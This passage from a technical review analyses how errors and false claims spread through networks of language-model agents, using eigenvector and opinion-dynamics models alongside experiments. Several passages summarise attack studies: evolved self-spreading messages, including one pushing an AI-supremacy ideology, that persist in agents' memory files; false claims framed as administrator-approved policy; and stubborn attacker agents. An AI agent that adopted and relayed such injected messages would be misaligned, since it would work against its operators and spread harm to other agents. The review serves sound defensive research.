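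This happens because the eigenvectors partly cancel at the start. The matrix has a second eigenvector, with eigenvalue −0.5, in which the orchestrator's entry is 1 and each worker's is −2. The seed, with 1 for the orchestrator and 0 for everyone else, is half of (1, 2, 2, …) plus half of (1, −2, −2, …), so the workers' entries of +1 and −1 cancel. In each round, the first part keeps 90% of its size and the second keeps 50%. After three rounds they are at 73% and 12.5% of their original sizes, leaving each worker at 0.60.

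A matrix A is normal if AAᵀ = AᵀA, where Aᵀ is the matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Every symmetric matrix is normal. The eigenvectors of a normal matrix are at right angles to each other, so they can't cancel in this way. If a normal matrix's growth factors are all below 1, the size of the list (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) shrinks in every round. In a non-normal matrix, some eigenvectors are not at right angles, and a small list can be the sum of two large ones that nearly cancel. The resulting early growth is called transient growth.

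A plain count of affected agents can rise briefly even with a normal matrix, because a failure can pass from one badly affected agent to many slightly affected ones. A star with strength 0.05 in both directions has the same eigenvalues as the broadcasting orchestrator, but in the linear model its count peaks at 3.4, compared with 61 for the orchestrator.

*Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (Asllani, Lambiotte and Carletti, 2018) describes a test for transient growth in continuous time. It uses the symmetric version of the matrix, (A + Aᵀ)/2, whose largest eigenvalue sets the fastest possible initial growth. For the broadcasting orchestrator this eigenvalue is about 5, so an error can grow at first if β/δ is above 0.2, but it keeps growing only if β/δ is above 2. The symmetric matrix is therefore useful for testing for initial growth, but not for long-run growth.

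In the model of spreading errors used here, early growth cannot tip a team into a lasting cascade below the threshold, because there is no second stable state and the error always fades in the end. Muolo, Asllani and colleagues (2018), in *Patterns of non-normality in networked systems*, did find such tipping in a model of two reacting chemicals on a network. Small disturbances pushed the system into a different stable state, although the standard test had classed the original state as stable. Equally small disturbances had no such effect when the links were symmetric. Agents could behave more like the chemicals if, for example, they accepted a claim only after hearing it from several colleagues.

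*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) derives stability thresholds for networks of language-model agents, assuming that links are symmetric. It acknowledges that these thresholds may not be conservative enough when links are asymmetric.

### Small changes that move the eigenvalues

The eigenvalues of a non-normal matrix can also be very sensitive to small errors in the link strengths. Adding one link of strength 0.001 from the last agent in the twelve-agent chain back to the first raises the largest eigenvalue to the twelfth root of 0.001, which is 0.56. The threshold for β/δ drops from infinity to 1.8, well below the fitted ratios. Over ten rounds, though, the new link has almost no effect on where the error goes.

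The pseudospectrum describes this sensitivity. It is the set of all eigenvalues the matrix could have after a change no larger than some chosen size ε. For a normal matrix, no eigenvalue can move by more than ε. In the broadcast example, adding the weak replies changes the matrix by 0.025, by the usual measure for matrices, and moves the largest eigenvalue from 0 to 0.5, twenty times as far.

The pseudospectrum also gives a guaranteed minimum for the largest transient growth. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) states the bound for repeated rounds, in which at least one starting list must grow by a factor equal to the Kreiss constant or more. This constant is the largest value, over all ε, of the distance the pseudospectrum extends beyond 1, divided by ε. For the broadcasting orchestrator with β = 0.4 and δ = 0.3, the constant is about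 3.9, and the largest actual growth is 6.1-fold, measured by the square root of the sum of squares.

An operator could not distinguish a strength of 0.001 from zero with any realistic number of runs. In a nearly one-way system, it may therefore be impossible to estimate the spectral radius with any confidence, even though a forecast for the next few rounds is still fairly reliable.

### Counting over a few rounds

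Many failures develop quickly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between an error's origin and its first symptom, and a range of two to eight. The leading eigenvector describes a pattern that may take more rounds than that to form.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, avoid the long run altogether. They treat each call to an agent as a separate node, so an orchestrator that acts three times becomes three nodes. Influence can only move forward in time, so even a system with feedback becomes a network without loops, and all the eigenvalues of its matrix W are 0. They then add up the effects along routes of every length:

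S = I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ

Here L is the number of links in the longest route. The sum has finitely many terms, so it needs no assumption about stability. In the twelve-agent chain with W = 0.92A, the first column of S adds up to 7.9, the expected number of affected agents found above.

To test the approach, Yu and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without an injected error. They measured how each agent's output changed when its input changed, and combined these local measurements to predict the change in the final output. Across three Qwen models and six workflows, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured changes, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the final change directly. This is good evidence that short-run effects can be computed from local ones, although the measurements have to be repeated for each workflow.

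Lin and colleagues compared a similar sum with the leading eigenvector on four real networks with two-way links. They simulated epidemics for five rounds from every possible seed, with infection probabilities between 0.01 and 0.1. The sum ranked the seeds almost perfectly, with rank correlations between 0.968 and 0.995, and did much better than the eigenvector. The two rankings converged as the number of rounds and the infection probability increased.

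For a team of agents, the same calculation can replace both eigenvectors. If each agent has one chance to pass the error to each reader, the calculation uses W = βA and stops after as many steps as the task allows. The total of column j of the resulting matrix is then an upper limit on the expected number of agents that an error at agent j affects. The total of row i measures how exposed agent i is to errors from the other agents.

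Parks and Alharthi offer a little more evidence against relying on eigenvalues. They summed routes of all lengths, giving longer ones less weight, and computed the condition number of the result, which measures how unevenly a matrix stretches different inputs. The condition number was 10 for a chain, 13 for a mesh and 29 for a star. When they altered a number early in the task, the final answer shifted by 238, 247 and 444 respectively, so both measures ranked the layouts in the same order. The spectral radius did not distinguish the mesh from the star. With only three layouts, the matching order could easily be luck.

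### How common non-normality is

One-way links alone don't make a matrix non-normal. In a ring where each agent passes its work to the next and the last passes it to the first, every link is one-way, but the matrix is normal. Asllani and colleagues found that non-normality is associated with hierarchy, few loops and few two-way links, and is greatest in networks with no loops.

Researchers measured non-normality in 18 real networks, including food webs, emails, citations and roads, on a scale from 0 for a normal matrix to 1 for a matrix whose eigenvalues are all 0. Sixteen scored 0.80 or higher. The exceptions were the road networks of Rome (0.28) and Chicago (0.19), where most streets allow traffic both ways. The broadcasting orchestrator would score 0.998 and the one-way chain exactly 1.

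Even in a network with a high score, an error may at first grow only slightly faster than the leading eigenvalue suggests. Enron's email network scored 0.99, but the eigenvalue that governs its initial growth was 85, about a fifth above its leading eigenvalue of 71. For two other email networks, the difference was under a tenth. Among citations to a 1967 paper, the eigenvalue for initial growth was 10.5 and the leading eigenvalue was 0, because papers normally cite only earlier ones. Pipelines of agents are like the citations in this respect. Agents that chat freely may be closer to the email networks, where the leading eigenvalue is a better guide to initial growth.

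*Epidemic threshold in directed networks* (Li, Wang and Van Mieghem, 2013) found that one-way links made up 84% of an Enron email network, 64% of Twitter and 25% of the blogging site LiveJournal. Holtz's figure implies about 80% for Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents. The paper also showed that in random networks with a given number of links, making every link one-way lowers the spectral radius by about 1. That reduction is large if each agent reads two others but negligible if each reads fifty.

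### Large random networks with one-way links

In a two-way network, feedback between a hub and its neighbours can concentrate the leading eigenvector. This feedback largely disappears when links run one way. *Localization and universality of eigenvectors in directed random graphs* (Metz and Neri, 2021) analyses the concentration that remains in very large networks with random one-way links.

If all links are equally strong, an agent's entry in the spread eigenvector is roughly proportional to the number of agents it reads, with no further amplification. In a network of a million agents that read ten others on average, a hub that reads 120 has an entry about 12 times the average and accounts for about 0.01% of the squared weight. In the two-way network of the same size described earlier, a hub with 120 links accounted for 45% of the squared weight.

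Hubs can still localize the eigenvector if the numbers of links vary so widely that the average of their fourth powers grows without limit as the network grows. For a power law, this requires an exponent of 5 or less. Otherwise, localization depends on how uneven the link strengths are. Let J be the strength of a randomly chosen link, c the average number of agents that an agent reads, and ⟨…⟩ an average over links. Metz and Neri found that when the leading eigenvalue stands apart from all the others, its eigenvector is localized if

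c³ < ⟨J⁴⟩/⟨J⟩⁴

If all links are equally strong, the right-hand side is 1, so the condition holds only when c is below 1, and such a network is already split into small pieces. If the strengths follow an exponential distribution, with many weak links and a few strong ones, the right-hand side is 24, and the eigenvector is localized if agents read fewer than 2.9 others on average. In that distribution, the strongest 20% of links have 52% of the total strength. This is about as uneven as the distribution of successful attacks over channels in *MESA*, although successful attacks are only a rough proxy for link strength.

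Müller and Metz applied this theory to the SIS model. In their networks, too, uneven transmission rates rather than hubs cause localization. When the average infection rate was half the recovery rate, the infection could reach a fixed share of the network only if nodes averaged at least two incoming links. Up to a point, this threshold did not depend on how the links were distributed or on the shape of the distribution of rates.

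That point comes when the gap between the two largest eigenvalues closes. If σ is the standard deviation of the infection rates and m is their mean, the gap exists only if c > 1 + σ²/m². At the threshold of two links, this gives the limit of σ = 0.5 mentioned earlier. With more variation, the leading eigenvalue is at the edge of a continuous band of others, and its eigenvector covers a vanishing share of the nodes. For σ = 0.6, the eigenvalue would give a threshold of 1.64 links, but the infection can't spread to a fixed share of the network below two. Above two, the outcome depends on the weakest links. In networks with 2.7 links per node, enough variation ended the epidemic when many rates were close to zero, but not when every rate was above a fixed minimum.

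Even while the gap exists, the IPR can indicate localization when the plain shares do not, because a few nodes with very large entries can dominate a sum of fourth powers while contributing little to the plain sum. For σ between 0.36 and 0.45, an operator who used the IPR as a forecast would expect the error to stay within a tiny fraction of the agents, but just above the threshold its expected cases are effectively spread over a tenth to a quarter of them.

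## What the communication graph leaves out

The spread eigenvector for an orchestrator with a hundred workers can have an IPR of 0.25, 0.01 or 0.98, even though the same agents read each other in all three cases. The difference comes from how agents combine what they read, which a graph of links doesn't show. The fourth premise, that the communication graph captures how failures travel, also leaves out new errors, differences between agents, and failures that need no link.

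### Adding and averaging

In the round-by-round model, each colleague who repeats a false claim adds to the chance that an agent adopts it. The model suits claims that an agent either accepts or rejects, but not estimates. An agent that reads forecasts of 10%, 20% and 30% will probably settle on a number within that range, not add them up to 60%.

The standard model of averaging comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot. If x(t) lists the agents' opinions at round t, then

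x(t+1) = Mx(t)

Entry m_ij of M is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's opinion. No weight is negative, and each row sums to 1. Multiplying a vector of ones by M therefore leaves it unchanged, so the spread eigenvector has the same entry for every agent, and its eigenvalue is 1. As long as every agent can reach every other, the IPR is 1/N whether the network is a star or a mesh.

The source eigenvector does depend on the network. Golub shows that, if the lengths of the network's loops also have no common divisor greater than 1, all agents converge on a weighted average of their starting opinions. The weights are the entries of the source eigenvector, scaled to sum to 1. Suppose each agent in the star gives half of the weight to its own opinion and divides the rest equally among the agents it reads. The orchestrator's starting opinion then counts for 50% of the consensus and each worker's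 for 0.5%. If the orchestrator starts 10 points too high, the consensus is 5 points too high, compared with 0.05 points for the same error in one worker.

The next table gives calculated values for the same star under three assumptions about link strength.

| Assumption | IPR of spread eigenvector | IPR of source eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| Every link has full strength | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each agent averages what it reads | 0.01 | 0.98 |
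| Each agent divides a fixed influence among its readers | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Averaging has no threshold, since the largest eigenvalue is always 1. An error reaches everyone, and only its size varies. Golub explains that a growing group averages away its members' independent errors if and only if the largest entry of the source eigenvector shrinks to zero. In the star, the orchestrator's entry stays at 50% however many workers there are, so its errors never average away. When agents average and the source eigenvector is localized, one agent can mislead all the others.

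*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) tested these predictions on groups of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents. The agents discussed topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds, with system prompts that told them how much weight to give themselves and their neighbours. They usually came close to agreement, and disagreement faded at about the speed predicted by the matrix's second-largest eigenvalue. But the source eigenvector failed to predict what they would agree on. With final opinions sorted into for, neutral and against, its predictions were right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

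This is a weak test of the individual weights because the starting positions were random, so the predicted consensus must usually have been close to neutral. A second set of 150 runs, each starting with a large majority on one side, is more informative. Groups that began in favour of Bitcoin could still turn against it, while groups that began against it tended to stay there. On veganism, the drift was towards being in favour. The model's own leanings apparently mattered more than which agents started with which opinion.

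Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found that some agents don't average their opinions with their peers'. Across 73,080 exchanges, he measured how eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters revised a stated probability after hearing from a peer. Some revised opinions fell outside the range between the two original opinions, and some moved away from the peer's. Moving away amounts to a negative weight, which the Perron–Frobenius theorem doesn't allow. He then used the measured responses to simulate 10,000 agents. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in outcomes, and four of the eight models ended up confidently believing false claims on every kind of network.

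The cause was a small drift in each exchange. If every round raises the average belief in a false claim by one percentage point, a group that starts at 30% is close to certain after 70 rounds, regardless of how the agents are linked. Larger models may drift less.

### Agents that hold to their starting view

Agents with fixed instructions may keep returning to their first answer. Friedkin and Johnsen added this to DeGroot's model in the 1990s, as *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) recounts:

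x(t+1) = Θx(0) + (I − Θ)Mx(t)

Θ is a diagonal matrix that gives each agent a stubbornness between 0 and 1. An agent with stubbornness 0 follows DeGroot's rule, and one with stubbornness 1 never changes its mind. If every agent can reach every other and at least one has some stubbornness, the spectral radius of (I − Θ)M is below 1, according to a lemma in *Intransigence or compromise* (2026). The opinions then settle at

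x* = (I − (I − Θ)M)⁻¹ Θx(0)

The inverse sums influence along routes of every length, and stubbornness weakens that influence at each step. An error can therefore stay close to its seed even though the spread eigenvector is uniform. Suppose all 101 agents in the star have stubbornness 0.2, each worker listens only to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator averages the workers. If one worker starts 10 points too high, it ends up 2 points too high and everyone else is off by less than 0.05. If the orchestrator starts 10 points too high, it ends up 5.6 points too high and every worker ends up 4.4 points too high. The spread eigenvector is the same in both cases, with an IPR of 0.01.

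Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, fitted this model to teams of four, six or eight agents running on six language models. The agents answered multiple-choice questions over ten rounds and reported a probability for each option. The fitted model accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in these probabilities, depending on the language model and the task. When the researchers fitted it only up to round 7 and used it to forecast rounds 8 to 10, it accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation.

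These forecasts may have been easy because the agents usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no change might also have done well. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, avoided this problem by predicting the changes from one round to the next. They ran 90 discussions of medical diagnoses, each with three agents in a one-way ring. The Friedkin–Johnsen model accounted for 30% to 37% of the variation in these changes in the runs used to fit it, but only 4% to 12% in other runs.

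In some of these discussions, the agents came to assign the correct diagnosis a higher probability than any of them had at the start. The Friedkin–Johnsen model can't produce this because it only averages current and starting opinions. Pokharel and Dantu proposed that each agent is also drawn to a hidden belief, which may differ from its first answer. The 2017 tutorial already allowed for this difference by separating an agent's fixed view from its initial opinion. For Llama-3.1-70B, adding the hidden belief raised the share of variation explained in unseen runs from about 5% to 44%. It did not improve predictions on average for Qwen3-32B and made them much worse for gpt-oss-20b.

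The standard Friedkin–Johnsen model seems to predict correctly how an attacker's position affects its influence. Abedini and colleagues derived from it that an attacker that never changes its answer has the most influence at the hub of a star, less in a fully linked team and the least as an outer agent in a star. In their experiments with six agents, the attacker turned 65% of initially correct agents to a wrong answer from the hub, 33% in the fully linked team and 24% as an outer agent. These results are compatible with Dhayalkar's finding, which concerns how well connected a whole network is rather than the position of a single stubborn agent.

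### Errors that arise along the way

An influence matrix describes how an existing error travels, but language models also make new errors as they work. Parks and Alharthi computed the condition number from a sum over routes called the successor representation, (I − 0.9M)⁻¹. They also expected the spectral radius of the successor representation to indicate how much error a team would accumulate.

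In a test of this, Qwen2.5-7B agents updated a number, a category and a level by fixed rules for 12 steps, with 100 trials for each layout. The chain used one agent per step. The star used four agents and a judge, and the mesh used four agents that saw each other's proposals before a majority vote.

| Layout | Spectral radius | Average cumulative error |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 2,094 |
| Mesh | 10 | 1,241 |
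| Star | 10 | 1,184 |

Parks and Alharthi report a rank correlation of −1 between spectral radius and error, although the tie between star and mesh makes it −0.87. They warn that three ranks carry "essentially no statistical power". The spectral radius also can't distinguish between most layouts, which is a better reason to distrust it here. Under averaging, the largest eigenvalue of M is always 1, so the successor representation has a spectral radius of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 on every network in which all agents can reach each other. Only the chain has a different spectral radius, because it has no loops.

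Parks and Alharthi explain the ranking with a model in which every agent adds a small random error at every step. If these errors are independent and have standard deviation σ, the chain's error after t steps has standard deviation σ√t. Averaging four agents at each step halves this error, so the chain should accumulate twice as much error as the other layouts. It actually accumulated 1.8 times as much as the star and 1.7 times as much as the mesh. The star and the mesh used several model calls per step, so some of the difference may come from the extra computation rather than the layout.

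New errors can also make localization nearly irrelevant in the model of adopted claims. In the star with 100 workers and full-strength links, setting β = 0.01 and δ = 0.2 puts β/δ at half the threshold. If every agent also has a 0.1% chance per round of making the mistake independently, the expected number of affected agents in the linear model settles at 0.74. With every link cut, it would still be about 0.5, so roughly two thirds of the cases would arise without any spread between agents.

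### Susceptible agents and lasting memory

Two agents that read the same message may respond very differently. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that spread by getting each agent that adopts them to pass them on. To produce messages that spread this way, they had a language model rewrite candidates over many generations and kept those that spread best.

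In one experiment, six coding agents shared a project, and one of them started with instructions to spread a harmful ideology about AI supremacy. The ideology spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. A second experiment used messages that asked agents to carry out an action and pass the request on. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to these as Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still immune. Susceptibility therefore depends on both the model and the message, so an operator can't give each agent a single susceptibility score that holds for every failure.

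An agent's instructions also had a large effect on whether it spread the messages. Agents with a task to do spread them less, mainly because they got distracted and forgot to pass them on. A paragraph in the system prompt warning about ideas that try to spread themselves stopped transmission entirely in the second experiment, and it remained effective when the researchers evolved new messages against it. Some warned agents persuaded the sender to remove the message from its own files.

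Multiplying each agent's row of the influence matrix by its susceptibility accounts for such differences. Suppose a warning makes the star's orchestrator 100 times less susceptible than its workers, whose own susceptibility doesn't change. The largest eigenvalue falls from 10 to 1, although the graph of links stays the same. As with the broadcasting orchestrator, the two eigenvectors now differ. The orchestrator's share of the squared weight falls from 50% to 1% in the spread eigenvector and rises to 99% in the source eigenvector.

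The second experiment also showed that memory matters. Agents met in pairs, and the researchers wiped their conversations after each meeting, so a message could survive only in files. When an agent had saved it in a file that was automatically added to its system prompt, the message infected the next agent 55% of the time. When it was in another file, the rate was 17%, mostly because the carrier never mentioned it. To infect one agent on average, a carrier would have to meet about two agents in the first case and six in the second. The links between agents were the same, so only the storage location can explain the difference.

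A shared file can also work like an extra agent. In the earlier two-way chain of six agents, no agent had more than 27% of the squared weight. Adding one file that all six can read and write, with links of the same strength, gives the file 33% and leaves no agent with more than 14%. It also nearly doubles the largest eigenvalue, from 1.8 to 3.5. An operator who drew the graph from messages alone would leave out the file, the node with the most weight.

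### Links that change during a task

In many systems, the influence matrix changes between stages. For example, an orchestrator first briefs its workers, and later they report back. The links run from orchestrator to workers in the briefing matrix and from workers to orchestrator in the reporting matrix. Neither matrix has any loops, so all their eigenvalues are 0. But if the two stages alternate, an error can return to the orchestrator repeatedly.

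The operator can describe the full cycle by multiplying the two matrices in order. With 100 workers and links of strength 1, the product's largest eigenvalue is 100, which is a factor of 10 per stage, the same as for the two-way star. But whether the pattern looks localized depends on when the operator measures it. If we ignore what agents retain from earlier stages, all the weight is on the workers after a briefing, with an IPR of 0.01, and on the orchestrator after the reports, with an IPR of 1.

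The strengths of links can change too, even if the links don't. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) applies the Friedkin–Johnsen model to language-model agents and finds that the weight of each agent's starting opinion depends on the question. Dhayalkar found that a message's wording changes its influence. In experiments by Abedini and colleagues, re-estimating the model's parameters after every round improved the forecasts. That would be expected if influence shifts during a discussion, but new data would improve most forecasts anyway.

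Link strengths measured in one system are risky to use in another. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) points out that fitted weights mix the agents' own behaviour with the effects of the graph. For example, a worker in a star network might look easily influenced only because it received messages from just one agent.

### Failures that need no link

Agents built on the same model can make the same mistake at the same time without communicating. Parks and Alharthi extended their model of random errors to this case. If the errors of k agents each have variance σ² and any two of them have correlation φ, the variance of their average is

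σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k

With φ = 0, four agents have a quarter of the variance of one, and a hundred agents have a hundredth. With φ = 0.5, four agents still have 62.5% of the variance of one, and a hundred have 50.5%. Adding more copies of the same model can't bring the variance below 50% of a single agent's.

Parks and Alharthi estimated from their experiment that the correlation was at most about 0.06, although their formula gives 0.09 for the ratio they measured between the chain and the star. Both values are low, but the task was mostly arithmetic with random slips. A shared misconception would produce a much higher correlation. The common drifts found by Yazici and colleagues and by Dhayalkar are closer to a shared misconception.

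One could add the shared model to the influence matrix as a node that affects every agent and reads none of them. Its row would contain only zeros, so its entry in the spread eigenvector would be 0 and the largest eigenvalue would stay the same. The model would have a nonzero entry only in the source eigenvector. In the star with 100 workers, if the added links have strength 1, that entry is 1.1 times the orchestrator's. A faulty update to the model would thus be more dangerous than a fault in the orchestrator, yet adding the model to the matrix would not change the spread eigenvector's IPR.

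The same applies to a search tool or reference document that every agent uses. It also applies to weaknesses an attacker can exploit, since a message that works on one copy of a model is likely to work on other copies with similar instructions.

### Sensitivity to small mistakes in the matrix

Any estimated influence matrix will have small errors, and localization can make them matter more. In *Localization Phenomena in Large-Scale Networked Systems*, Shukla and Bamieh (2024) studied this effect for the Laplacian, which is a diagonal matrix of each node's total link strength minus the network's matrix of links. They studied networks where influence is equally strong in both directions and some of the Laplacian's eigenvectors are localized.

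If a small unmodelled effect of size ε acts on node k, an eigenvalue moves by approximately

ε × v_k²

where v is its eigenvector, scaled as before. In an extended eigenvector, each squared entry is about 1/N, so the effect of a mistake at any one node disappears as the network grows. In a localized eigenvector, the squared entries at the peak stay large however many nodes there are. In an example with 200 nodes, the eigenvalues were about ten times as sensitive to a change at a node in the localized region as to one elsewhere.

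The same formula holds for a symmetric influence matrix if the mistake concerns how strongly an agent's own earlier output affects it. Suppose that such mistakes occur independently at every agent, with standard deviation ε. The variance of the resulting error in the largest eigenvalue is then ε² times the IPR, so the standard deviation is

ε × √IPR

For the star with 100 workers, the uncertainty is 0.5ε and the eigenvalue is 10. For 101 agents who all read each other, the uncertainty is 0.1ε and the eigenvalue is 100. As a fraction of the eigenvalue, the uncertainty is about 50 times as large in the star, where almost all of it comes from the orchestrator.

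How much this matters depends on the process. Shukla and Bamieh found that localized mistakes could destabilize networks of weakly damped oscillators, a common model of power grids, but would have little effect on simple averaging. In the model of adopted claims, misjudging the orchestrator could change the forecast from fading to growth if β/δ is close to the threshold. At the ratios fitted to AI agents, an error of a few percent in the eigenvalue would hardly change the forecast.

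## What experiments with AI agents show about how far failures spread

Experiments on small teams of language-model agents give little support to the idea that a localized eigenvector keeps a failure small. In the teams with the most localized spread eigenvectors, a planted error reached nearly every agent. In a test on networks with perfectly even eigenvectors, an error usually reached only two or three of the six agents. The experiments do support using the source eigenvector to find which agents are the most dangerous starting points for an error.

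### One planted error in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested teams of agents built with six popular frameworks, which are software kits for connecting agents. Each team had three or four agents, with roles such as architect, engineer and reviewer. The researchers wrote the same error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, into the instructions of the agent that starts the work, then recorded which agents adopted it.

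Agents counted as affected only if they adopted the notice in the sense defined earlier. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no count can miss agents that only partly absorb a false premise.

In five of the six frameworks, every agent was affected in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 3.6 of the four agents (89%) were affected. The error moved through the chains one agent at a time, and in the stars it reached the workers as soon as the hub had adopted it. Several teams included a reviewer, but the reviewer did not reliably stop the error.

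LangChain and MetaGPT pass work only forwards, so their spread eigenvectors have an IPR of 1, as in the one-way chain of twelve agents. An operator who used the IPR as a forecast would have expected one affected agent, but the averages were 3.6 and 4.

The wording of an error mattered more than the layout. In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues sent each team a single message with a false claim and checked whether the claim appeared in the finished work. They ran each combination of framework, task type and wording 60 times. When the message stated the claim plainly, it almost never appeared in the finished work, except on one set of mathematics tasks in MetaGPT, where it appeared in 47% of runs. When the message presented the claim as company policy or as approved by an administrator, it appeared in at least 85% of runs in five frameworks, whatever the task type. In CrewAI the figure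 was only 32% to 52%, although CrewAI has the same star layout as LangGraph, where the figure was 100%.

### Where the error starts

The best evidence in favour of eigenvectors comes from changing where the error starts. When Xie and colleagues planted the error at the hub, it reached 100% of agents in both star frameworks. When they planted it at a worker, it reached 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The hub has the largest entry in the source eigenvector, so the eigenvector correctly identifies the more dangerous starting point. But the error did not stay at the hub, where the eigenvector has the most weight, and instead spread from there to every agent.

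The size of the gap is harder to explain. If links are equally strong in both directions, the hub's eigenvector entry in a star with three workers is only 1.7 times a worker's, but the measured gaps are 6.3-fold and 10.3-fold. The round-by-round model predicts an even smaller gap. With the values fitted to a star (β = 0.67 and no recovery), an error that starts at a worker should reach 98% of the team within five rounds, so an error that starts at the hub could spread only slightly further.

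This is probably because the workers influence the hub much less than it influences them. In the linear model, gaps of 6.3 and 10.3 in the source eigenvector would require the hub to influence each worker about 13 and 35 times as strongly as the worker influences the hub. These ratios are rough. One affected agent makes up 25% of a team of four, so the rates for workers suggest that the seeded worker itself often failed to pass the error on.

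Xie and colleagues rank seeds by the spread eigenvector, but the source eigenvector is the correct one when influence is unequal, as explained earlier. In a star with three workers, the two eigenvectors give opposite rankings once the hub influences each worker more than three times as strongly as each worker influences the hub. The hub then has the smallest entry in the spread eigenvector, so their rule would rank a worker as the most dangerous seed, which contradicts their own results.

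### What the fitted values can establish

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran a separate test that used a random codeword instead of a false claim. Five agents exchanged messages for five rounds, with 20 runs for each layout. An agent counted as affected if its output contained the exact codeword. The spectral radii in the table are calculated from the layouts.

| Layout | β | δ | Spectral radius | Agents affected at the end |
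|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0 to 1.7, depending on the links | 82% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |

The mesh's fitted ratio β/δ is 14.8, which is 59 times its threshold of 0.25. In the star, δ is 0, so any transmission is above the threshold. The leading growth factor is about 2.3 a round in the star and 2.5 in the mesh. At these rates, one affected agent becomes five in about two rounds, so the early stage that the eigenvector describes ends almost immediately. The one-way chain is below the threshold for any β, yet the codeword reached 92% of its agents.

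The estimates of δ are probably too low. Once every agent in a run had repeated the codeword, Xie and colleagues recorded all of them as affected in every later round, so the data exclude any recovery after that point. A codeword also has no meaning to accept or reject, so the test measures how readily agents copy text, which may differ from how readily they believe it.

The fit also doesn't test the pattern across agents. Xie and colleagues started every agent in the model at the same probability, then chose β and δ to match the average share of affected agents in four later rounds, but many different patterns could produce the same average. The fits cover only five agents, five rounds and one tracked string, so they can't establish how a team of a hundred would behave, whether β and δ stay constant during a long task, or what happens when several errors interact.

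Other fits in the same paper, to records of actual attacks, give widely varying values of the ratio β/δ. For AutoGen, where all agents read each other, one fit gives about 180 and another gives 2.6, so the ratio is very uncertain. But even 2.6 is nearly eight times the threshold for four agents connected this way.

The comparison that produced the fit with the ratio of 2.6 also covers LangGraph's star, where β is 0.42 and δ is 0.08. With these values and enough rounds, the model settles at 84% of agents affected in both teams. The measured final shares, without any defence, were 80% in the star and 76% in the mesh. The star's more concentrated eigenvector makes almost no difference this far above the threshold.

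But a high ratio doesn't guarantee that an error spreads quickly. In the attacks on CrewAI, only 42% of agents were affected at the end, although the fitted ratio was 19 times the star's threshold. In the model, about 92% would eventually be affected. Either the task ended before the error could spread that far, or the model describes CrewAI badly. The model was typically off by about 22 percentage points there, which supports the second explanation.

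### Repeated claims and even networks

Niu and colleagues tested networks at the opposite extreme, where all agents have equal entries in the leading eigenvector. They connected six copies of Grok 4.3 in a ring, in a network where each agent had four neighbours, and in a mesh. One agent started with a wrong answer to a two-option question about a fictional situation. In the first step, a third of the agents that heard the wrong answer adopted it in all three networks. The researchers let the exchange run to its end on 12 questions. In those runs, 20% of the other agents in the ring and 33% in each of the two denser networks adopted the wrong answer.

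Counting the agent that started with the error, that is 2 affected agents out of six in the ring and 2.7 in the denser networks. If each affected agent had an independent one-in-three chance of persuading each agent it talked to, the expected number would be 2.0 in the ring, which matches, but 4.4 in the mesh, far above the observed 2.7.

The results for all three networks fit a different assumption, that each agent decides once, with a one-in-three chance of accepting the claim, however many others repeat it. The expected numbers are then 2.0, 2.6 and 2.7. Twelve questions are too few to be sure, but the result casts doubt on the round-by-round model's basic assumption that each additional colleague who repeats a claim makes an agent more likely to adopt it. If repetition has no effect, dense groups and feedback between a hub and its workers amplify errors much less than the spectral radius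 suggests.

### Comparing spread with localization

No published study appears to compute an IPR for a network of AI agents. Parks and Alharthi come close, but they compare errors with the spectral radius and the condition number. Qian and colleagues compute IPRs for real networks from other fields. The published layouts of the teams above are enough to calculate the IPR of the spread eigenvector, assuming that all links are equally strong. The numbers of affected agents in the next table include the seed.

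| Team | Agents | IPR | Effective number, 1/IPR | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain (one-way) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3.6 |
| MetaGPT (one-way) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| LangGraph, CrewAI (star) | 4 | 0.33 | 3 | 4 |
| AutoGen, CAMEL (mesh) | 3 | 0.33 | 3 | 3 |
| Grok 4.3, ring | 6 | 0.17 | 6 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3, four neighbours each | 6 | 0.17 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Grok 4.3, mesh | 6 | 0.17 | 6 | 2.7 |

The numbers in the last column don't rise with the effective number, though they would if localization predicted containment. The two experiments used different models, errors and ways of counting, so this isn't evidence that localization makes errors spread further. The stars are also too small for a real test, since an effective number of three out of four agents is hardly localized.

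*Contagion Networks* (2026) comes closer to a direct measurement. It estimates an influence matrix for three language models, which describes how much one model's preferences when judging answers carry over to another. The matrix has a spectral radius of 1.296, although every entry is below 1, and the strongest link between two different models is 0.163.

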